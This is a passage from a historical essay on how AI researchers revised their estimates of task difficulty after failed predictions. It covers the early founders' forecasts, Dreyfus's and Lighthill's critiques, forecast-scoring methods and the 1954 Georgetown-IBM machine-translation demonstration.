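# How AI researchers revised their estimates of task difficulty after failed predictions, 1955 to 2026

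## What a difficulty estimate is and how to judge a correction

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. Since the field began in the mid-1950s, its researchers have predicted how many years it would take for a machine to translate a newspaper, beat the world chess champion, drive through a city or match people at everything. Many of the predicted dates passed with the task undone, while machines did other tasks years before specialists expected. After both kinds of error, researchers had to revise, often in public, how hard they thought the remaining problems were. It is much less clear that these revisions made their next estimates more accurate.

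A difficulty estimate is a judgement of how much time, effort or new insight a task will need before a machine can do it. A contractor can price a bridge by looking at other bridges, but someone estimating a task that no machine has done has no finished example and may not even know what kind of work is missing. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, split that work into grind and insight. Grind is work that enough labour and money will finish, and people predict its timing tolerably well. Video games, for example, ship late but rarely absurdly late. Insight is an idea nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom predicted when someone would prove it, though its age suggested that a proof wasn't close. They at least knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas if human-level AI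 needs new insights, a forecaster doesn't even know what those insights are.

Many AI forecasts implicitly assume that only grind remains, meaning work that takes effort but no new ideas. Forecasters usually predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power, and they read the date off the trend in computer speed. That works only if they have also shown that no new ideas are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often omit that step.

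A second reason to expect trouble is slow feedback. Psychologists who study expertise find that experts judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out the next day, but a researcher who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may have retired before the outcome is known. Some forecasters get feedback earlier by splitting the problem up and making interim predictions that fall due sooner.

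### Demonstration, dependable use and general intelligence

"When will machines be able to do this?" can mean the date of a first demonstration or of dependable use. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. In August 2026 Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a number he calls tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. Someone who predicted in 1985 that cars would drive themselves by 1990 was right if they meant a first demonstration, but wrong by more than three decades if they meant dependable use.

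A careful forecaster gives separate dates for when a technology will be demonstrated, sold and affordable. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks does this for a robot that can get around almost any American home. He lists a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

The gap between demonstration and dependable use also exists in software, where it is easy to calculate. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) made of questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It compares how often a model succeeds at least once in four attempts with how often it succeeds in all four. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at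 least once (1 − 0.2⁴) and a 41% chance of succeeding all four times (0.8⁴). One success is enough for a demonstration, but a hospital or a bank would care about the 41%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which tests AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, reports that their reliability improves more slowly than their accuracy. A forecaster who extends the accuracy curve will therefore tend to predict dependable use too early.

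General machine intelligence is another distinct target, because reliable success at one task doesn't show how close machines are to doing the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a family of related concepts and cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

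### The ratio of actual to predicted time

A simple way to score a forecast is to divide the number of years the task took, counted from the forecast, by the number of years predicted. If a researcher says in 1990 that a machine will fold laundry in ten years, and one first does so in 2015, the ratio is 25/10, or 2.5. A ratio above 1 means the researcher underestimated the difficulty, and a ratio below 1 means they overestimated it. A plain average of these ratios is misleading because ratios of 2 and ½ are errors of the same size in opposite directions, yet they average to 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the forecaster leaned toward optimism.

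If no machine had folded laundry by 2026, the researcher's ratio would be at least 3.6 and still rising. A missed deadline gives only a lower bound like this until the task is done. Studying only failed forecasts also makes past forecasters seem more optimistic than they were, because short forecasts fail first. Suppose, in a variant of an example from AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all of the ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two thirds of the twenty-year forecasts and one third of the thirty-year forecasts have.

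Most old forecasts are harder to score than the laundry one. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasts of ten years or more and could draw few lessons from them. Some had clear targets, such as a 1972 forecast of the concentration of carbon dioxide in 2000, but others were ambiguous. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. What counts as meeting a target can also change after the forecast. When Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis would not reach fifty big American cities before 2028, he meant cars that needed no human help. By 2026 he had decided to count services whose remote staff step in when a car gets stuck. Another weakness of his "no earlier than" forecasts is that they stay correct however late the event happens.

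Forecasters' calibration can't be judged unless they state how confident they are. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is very well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but poorly calibrated if they gave each one 90%. Most of the forecasters Muehlhauser studied gave no number, or wrote "likely". They also gave no baseline, such as a simple continuation of the existing trend, so an impressive record may only mean that the questions were easy. They had little reason to be careful, because as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever went back to check the results. Resolved forecasts are even scarcer for general machine intelligence, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses.

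### Three tests of a durable lesson

Researchers whose forecasts fail usually change something about how they estimate difficulty. That change is a recalibration, whether or not it improves their estimates. It must pass three tests to count as a durable lesson.

A correction must carry over to new tasks. The laundry researcher may learn that cloth is hard for robot hands. If that improves the next estimate for shirts but not for washing dishes, the researcher has learned a fact about cloth but hasn't become better at judging difficulty in general.

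A correction must also outlast the people who learned it. Embarrassment can make a generation of researchers cautious, and so can an AI winter, a period when disappointment reduces funding and interest in the field. But that caution may disappear when those researchers retire or when funding returns.

The last test is whether later scores improve for both underestimates and overestimates. After the laundry failure, our researcher might triple every estimate. Suppose the next task looks like nine years' work and takes six. The unadjusted estimate would have scored 6/9, or 0.67, while the tripled one scores 6/27, or 0.22. This is overcorrection, an adjustment so strong that it produces the opposite error. Refusing to give dates avoids embarrassment but also fails the test, because it leaves no estimate to score.

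Anyone applying these tests already knows the outcome, which makes old mistakes look more foolish than they were. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) advises judging a forecast by what its author could have known when making it. It also advises working from the original wording, since people misremember their own failed predictions as having been right.

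### The historical record and its gaps

The best-known attempt to collect the forecasts began at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onward and gathered 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a usable timeline for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to one year. He took the midpoint of any range, and he left the date unchanged if the forecast was for AI a little below or above human level. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that the midpoint rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

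Armstrong and Sotala reported that the predicted dates varied widely, with experts commonly fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions placed AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. They found no sign that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, as a popular joke about the field has it. They also concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts.

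That last finding, which many people remember best, was a mistake. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. As she explains in the group's *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the authors had apparently misread a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". Five people, among them Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and the amateur groups. Both authors accepted the correction, though their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh had already repeated the claim. The database therefore doesn't show whether experts do better than amateurs.

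Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argues that there are still other reasons to distrust expert timelines: the experts contradict one another, many of their past predictions failed, and the task offers little chance to build skill. The disagreement seems the strongest reason, because when forecasts lie fifty years apart, most of them must be badly wrong, whichever one is right.

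The cluster is shakier. Armstrong recounted the data by profession, using a wider window of 10 to 25 years ahead:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but the habit looks strongest among people who specialized in general AI and much weaker among other AI researchers. Cynics say forecasters pick dates near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check. AI Impacts considers the evidence for that motive weak, and notes that a reasonable person can keep forecasting the same wait as time passes. If a breakthrough has a one-in-thirty chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about twenty years, and it is still about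 twenty years after a decade without one.

A larger objection is that most of the database comes from a few groups of people. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries and added some missing forecasts, which left 65. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of these came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one writer, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders had been active on the mailing lists. The searchers thus found the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. They found only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have produced a different history.

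Famous wrong predictions are an even worse sample, because people repeat them for having been wrong. Optimists were also more likely to be on record in the first place. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical writers working on books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it, so only their predictions are recorded. People who think AI is near are also more likely to choose a career in it, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates the resulting bias at decades. Some predictions are also misquoted. Muehlhauser looked for the originals of the most-quoted forecasts by the pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, and found that Simon's were milder in context and that a journalist may have invented Minsky's.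 The great majority of early AI papers gave no timetable for human-level machines.

In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence, and 42% said it would take more than fifty years. By contrast, all six public forecasts from before 1980 in the cleaned database put human-level AI less than thirty years away.

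## The founders' forecasts of general machine intelligence, 1955 to 1973

Most of the early public forecasts came from a few people who founded the field. Its name comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which suggested that ten men study the subject for two months in 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, both young mathematicians, wrote it with Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design the IBM 701 computer. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

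McCarthy and his colleagues wrote in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal that in one summer a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems they listed. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong. That seems harsh, since the sentence was hedged and didn't promise an intelligent machine. But McCarthy had hoped for more than he wrote down. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying at a 2006 conference that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

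The four men also thought the main difficulty was that nobody knew how to write the programs. Computers of the time might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, they wrote, but "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity".

### The forecasts in context

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of a talk that Herbert Simon wrote with Allen Newell and gave to operations researchers at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He also said that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human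 mind, but he placed this only "in a visible future". One reader gave would-be prophets the mock advice "Never make negative predictions" in a *Letter to the Editor* of the same journal.

In 1960, Simon made his best-known forecast, that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he discussed comparative advantage, the economic principle that people keep the jobs where a machine's advantage over them is smallest, even if the machine could do those jobs too. He expected people to go on operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The context does remove the cost condition from Simon's forecast, but it doesn't weaken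 the claim that machines would be able to do all human work, because comparative advantage only determines who does a job when both people and machines could do it. Machines still could not do all human work in 2026, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 66/20, or 3.3.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave more careful estimates. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He made this guess on the condition that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

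Good reasoned from evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about the last million years produced anything human. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate that machine and ask it to design a better one. This argument identifies which part of the work is hard but doesn't imply a date, and Good presented 1978 as a guess "for what it is worth".

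Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 and lived until 2016. By 1967 he had dropped the "may". He wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was predicting this for the 1990s.

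A much shorter forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Darrach wrote about, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context and that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Muehlhauser found no copy of Minsky's rebuttal, and Minsky's later account of his 1970 views may not be accurate. The 1967 sentence is more reliable evidence of his optimism.

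Other prominent scientists were doubtful at the time. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1961 he told a panel that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer that would be very hard to invent. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". On the same panel, Minsky bet that an IBM computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed Simon and Minsky after under fifteen hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than forty. He admits that he can't set aside what he knows now.

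### Why the early programs encouraged optimism

The founders could cite working programs. Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in elementary logic. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) recounts that the program's supporters called one of its proofs more elegant than the one in the book.

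Newell and Simon's next program was the General Problem Solver. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, looked for a rule that would reduce the difference, applied it and repeated the process. This procedure was not specific to logic, and the program also solved a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Newell and Simon offered it as a theory of human problem solving. If they were right, the hard part was over, and the remaining work was to give the program knowledge of one subject after another.

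Armstrong and colleagues argue that this optimism was reasonable in the 1950s. Computers already did calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had shown that understanding an English sentence was harder. The founders had also built careers on turning messy problems into simple models, which they then improved. The founders could still have been more doubtful, because their successes might have come from the easiest problems and because the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary for intelligence.

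A program by the logician Hao Wang should have worried them more than it did. It proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, using a fixed procedure for settling problems of that class and none of the rules of thumb that Newell and Simon considered central to thought. The theorems were evidently easy for a computer, so proving them was weak evidence that the Logic Theorist's methods would work on hard problems.

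### Combinatorial explosion

Combinatorial explosion is the technical reason that successes on small problems didn't extend to larger ones. The number of possibilities multiplies with every step. Suppose a problem offers ten choices at each step, and a computer checks 1,000 complete sequences of choices a second. It can check all 10³ sequences of three steps in one second, but the 10¹² sequences of twelve steps would take about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

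Researchers tried to narrow the search with heuristics, rules of thumb that discard unpromising choices. The last column below assumes a heuristic that leaves only three of the ten choices at each step.

| Steps in the solution | Time to check all ten choices | Time with three choices left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 second | 0.03 seconds |
| 6 | 17 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| 12 | 32 years | 9 minutes |
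| 24 | 32 trillion years | 9 years |

This heuristic would cut the running time on a twelve-step problem from 32 years to nine minutes, and a researcher who tested it on such problems could easily believe that the combinatorial explosion was under control. The same program would take nine years on a problem twice as long. The heuristic might also discard the only choice that led to the solution, and one that works for logic may be useless for another subject.

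The founders knew about the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy and colleagues had already said that trying every possible answer in order was inefficient. But they mistakenly expected a few general heuristics to control the explosion.

### Dreyfus's critique

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed early attack on the forecasts. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, hired him as a consultant on its AI work through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. Newell and Simon led that work. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began by comparing their field's promises with its results.

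Dreyfus found the same sequence in game playing, problem solving and translation: a dramatic early success, then unexpected difficulty. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but none had by 1965. Pattern recognition had been difficult from the start, and Dreyfus found a forecast there that failed even after a correction. In 1957 Edwin Reifler expected a machine that could read a whole printed page at a glance in about two years. In 1959 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, quoted Reifler's and said the best estimate he knew of for a reliable, versatile print reader was five years. That was still too short, since in 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard could foresee machines reading only very uniform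 material, such as typescript.

Dreyfus then tried to explain the pattern. He argued that people think in three ways that the programs lacked.

Dreyfus used the term "fringe consciousness" for the background awareness that draws attention to what matters. A chess player, for example, notices that a rook looks undefended and only then starts to calculate. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions per move. Dreyfus inferred that something other than rapid search must direct the player's attention to the rook.

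People also separate what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its proofs by ignoring minor details. But before running it, they had sorted its twelve logical rules into eight that made large changes to a formula and four that made small ones. In Dreyfus's view, the insight lay in that sorting, which the programmers had done themselves.

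Dreyfus's remaining item was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one distance when said to a child in a crowd and another when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, where it could perhaps mean a mile. People interpret the phrase as precisely as the situation requires. A program needs explicit rules, so a programmer would have to list every fact that might matter. Dreyfus thought this was impossible outside closed systems such as games.

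From this he derived a forecast for each type of task:

| Type of activity | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | Good |
| Non-formal | Everyday language, riddles, recognizing distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, routine logic | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, difficult theorems | Slight |

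Simon and his colleagues saw intelligence as a continuous scale, on which each success brought them closer to the top. Dreyfus thought the scale had gaps, and compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. He concluded that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do. He argued that researchers should meanwhile build systems in which people supplied the judgement and computers did the calculation.

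### Replies to Dreyfus and later verdicts

According to Brey, Newell and Simon vigorously criticized Dreyfus's report. The longest surviving reply considered here is Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a scathing draft from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Papert said that the field hadn't stagnated, that Dreyfus had relied on old papers, and that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his own paper was in press. In Papert's view, the field looked stagnant to outsiders because it was young and moving from whole demonstrations to specific technical problems, as aviation had done.

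Papert's better arguments were about what a failure shows. Papert objected that Dreyfus would consider the most obvious method for a task, find that it failed, and conclude that no method could succeed. Dreyfus also relied on how thinking feels, which is poor evidence of how a machine must do the same job. And he judged all digital computers by the tiny machines of the 1950s, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

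In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, which helped others make a mistake similar to the one Papert had seen in Dreyfus. A perceptron is a simple neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting the connections between artificial neurons. Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, had expected such devices to eventually form concepts and translate languages. Minsky and Papert proved that a network with one layer can't compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on, though networks with more layers can. According to a standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, funding for neural networks still fell to almost nothing soon afterward. Rosenblatt had underestimated the difficulty, and funders overcorrected by abandoning an approach that later worked.

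Dreyfus's reputation has risen since. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading Dreyfus's report in 2016 he judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He found that AI researchers had hardly answered it and had often misstated it when they did. Armstrong and colleagues agree that Dreyfus was remarkably prescient, but note that digital computers had since beaten everyone at chess and could translate most passages at least understandably. They add that a sensible reader in 1965 would still have had good reason to trust the experts over an outsider with no technical record.

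The success of neural networks supports Dreyfus's view that hand-written rules would fail, but undermines his view of what digital hardware could do. He had quoted Shannon's hope for a computer in which no single component performs a simple, describable function and which works naturally with patterns and vague similarities. That is a fair description of a modern neural network, which learns from examples much that programmers never managed to write down as rules. But these networks run on digital computers. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus on the ground that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the methods of his day. This defence only partly works, because Dreyfus concluded that nothing could then be done directly towards intelligent machines, and that the long-term hope lay in "non-digital automata".

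In a 1988 essay, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus contrasted researchers who manipulated symbols and took problem solving as their model of intelligence with those who simulated neurons and took learning as theirs. Chauvet reads the essay as a defence of the neural-network approach. He also thinks that Dreyfus's sequence of success, criticism and difficulty repeats about every thirty years, with rounds of criticism in 1958, 1988 and 2018. Three rounds are little evidence for a cycle, and the stagnation expected after 2018 had not come by late 2026. A forecaster who applied Dreyfus's pattern to neural networks in 2018 would have overestimated the difficulty of further progress.

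### The Lighthill report

Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, wrote the criticism that changed AI funding in Britain. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research and asked him for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and warned that his report was a highly personal view. The Council published it with comments by other scientists as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*.

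Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print. Category C was using computers to model the brain and nervous system. He approved of both in principle, though he thought both had often disappointed. Category B was building robots, by which he meant any device that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job. Its supporters justified it as a bridge between automation and brain research, but Lighthill thought it had disappointed most. General-purpose methods had run into combinatorial explosion, and programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject.

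The report caused what its later editors call a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, lasting almost a decade. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, Lighthill expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would join psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work in between. Researchers were still working on general AI in 1998, when the 25 years ended.

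In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy answered that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main purpose, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems in general, whether the solver was a person or a machine. Lighthill was disappointed that programs needed so much built-in knowledge, but McCarthy said that how to represent knowledge was one of the problems AI was trying to solve. He also said that the field had recognized combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it.

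McCarthy admitted that some researchers had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for proving theorems. He said the inventors of the General Problem Solver and of a later system called PLANNER had believed that any knowledge or problem-solving skill would fit their scheme, and that this belief had led to published predictions with dates. The predictions might have come true if the schemes had been as general as their inventors thought, but "regrettably they were mistaken". McCarthy also complained of papers that reported a computer doing something new without explaining how the program worked. Without knowing why a program succeeded, forecasters cannot tell which harder problems it will also solve.

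### Longer forecasts, then silence

By then several of the founders had lengthened their estimates. In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. In 1970 he publicly gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central estimate in 1962 had been 1978, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. No machine had met his definition by late 2026. The actual wait is therefore at least 4 times as long as he predicted in 1962 and at least 2.3 times as long as he predicted in 1970. Even the late end of his 1970 range, 2004, was more than two decades too early.

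McCarthy later lengthened his forecast and added what the work would require. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years" and would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. The range, from 1982 to 2477, was too wide to plan around. The remark about Einsteins was more informative, because it meant that the field lacked necessary ideas and that money alone wouldn't bring the date closer. The founders had expected mainly to extend ideas they already had.

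Opinion was divided just before the Lighthill report appeared. In Michie's 1972 survey, 27% of respondents expected adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% expected it in twenty to fifty years, and 42% thought it was more than fifty years away (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). A majority therefore expected it by 2022, which proved too early. The survey can't show whether the field had become more cautious, because Muehlhauser found no earlier survey to compare it with. The doubters may have been there all along without publishing dates. The organizers also didn't ask respondents how confident they were.

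After about 1973, few experts discussed HLMI as something that might arrive within decades, partly because researchers had learned how hard the problems were. The computer designer Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory growing explosively when he visited as a student in 1974. When he joined a few years later, the problems looked harder, because methods that worked in simple demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger problems. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford AI researcher, recalled that during the 1970s the field turned from general problem solvers to programs with expert knowledge of one subject, partly because general systems had proved so hard to build. This change in their work is better evidence that researchers had revised their beliefs about difficulty than a change in what they told reporters would be.

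Hardly anyone announced dates for human-level machines between 1975 and 1985, a decade Nilsson calls "boomtimes" for AI, when industry and government provided plenty of money. The lack of forecasts lasted longer than a bad mood would have, and fear of losing funds can't fully explain it.

Concern for reputation may explain more of it. When McCarthy asked the inventors of general schemes to state their hopes in a "more guarded" form, he said that this would be a relief to everyone else in the field. He was asking them to embarrass their colleagues less often. Asked in effect when chess programs should reach master level, he wrote that he didn't see how to set a date by which failure should count as a disappointment for AI as a whole. That was honest, but it left the next generation of researchers without a better way to estimate.

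In 1955 the Dartmouth group wrote that the main obstacle was knowing what programs to write, and twenty years of failed predictions showed how large that obstacle was. Little of this lesson seems to have reached the people who still gave dates. The MIRI searchers found three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three set their dates by extending the trend in computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

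## Machine translation, 1954 to today

Researchers were predicting when machine translation would arrive before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University invited journalists to IBM's New York headquarters to watch a computer, run by an operator who knew no Russian, translate more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Most of the sentences were about chemistry ("Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes"), and about a dozen covered politics, law and other general subjects. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute and led the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be translating in important areas of several languages. In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, on the front page of the *New York Times*, Plumb (1954) wrote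 that there were no foreseeable limits to the number of words the device could store.

### What the 1954 program could do

The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs how they worked. Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin chose the sentences first, and the dictionary held only the word stems and endings those sentences needed. Each entry had at most two English equivalents, and number codes determined which one the computer printed.

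The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean coal or angle. Its code made the program check the next entry, the word's ending. The code for the ending *-a* selected the second translation, so the program translated *ugla* as "angle", and another rule put "of" in front of it. This choice relied on a real feature of Russian, and the method would have worked in other sentences.

Other codes worked only for the demonstration sentences. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them by checking a code on the preceding word. Garvin had given the name Vladimir the code for "appears" because the only sentence that combined the name with this verb said that he appears for work late in the morning. The program would have mistranslated a sentence that used the verb after his name to mean "constitutes". The demonstration included no questions, negatives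 or subordinate clauses, and hardly any sentences that needed "the" or "a", which Russian lacks.

Hutchins doesn't consider the demonstration a fraud. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated many more chemistry sentences if they followed the same few patterns. But nobody could have extended it to general Russian. Dostert thought otherwise, and told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had needed one rule for about every 42 entries, so he expected each rule to cover nearly five times as many words, even though the larger vocabulary would include harder ones. IBM stated in its press release that even this small sample of two languages had taken two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile. That was a better clue to the difficulty of translation, but few reporters repeated it.

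### Bar-Hillel's change of mind

Bar-Hillel, the logician who collected failed predictions, corrected this one as a researcher in the field. In 1951 MIT gave him what was probably the world's first post in machine translation, and in 1952 he organized the first conference on it. By his estimate, the field then had the equivalent of three full-time researchers. By the end of 1958 it had between 200 and 250, at a cost of about three million dollars a year.

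Bar-Hillel had never been as optimistic as Dostert. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1951) wrote that accurate translation without human help was not achievable in the foreseeable future, because machines couldn't tell which meaning of an ambiguous word was intended. To do so, a machine would have to know how often words occur together in sequences, or have a "learning" organ, which engineers had barely begun to develop. He recommended that people and machines share the work. Bar-Hillel (1953) added that full automation would take trillions of bits of storage, programs that improved by learning, or both.

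These were forecasts of a long wait, with a description of what was missing. He did have some hope at the time, because he thought computers could master vocabulary and grammar, and that scientific prose might contain enough formal clues to make up for a machine's lack of understanding.

In October and November 1958, Bar-Hillel visited almost all the main American research groups and came away much more pessimistic. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) reported that early progress had convinced many researchers that a working system was "just around the corner", but that the many problems they had solved were only the simplest ones. He now believed that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

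### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel made his argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In his example, a boy named John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages use different words for the two. Readers understand that it means the playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

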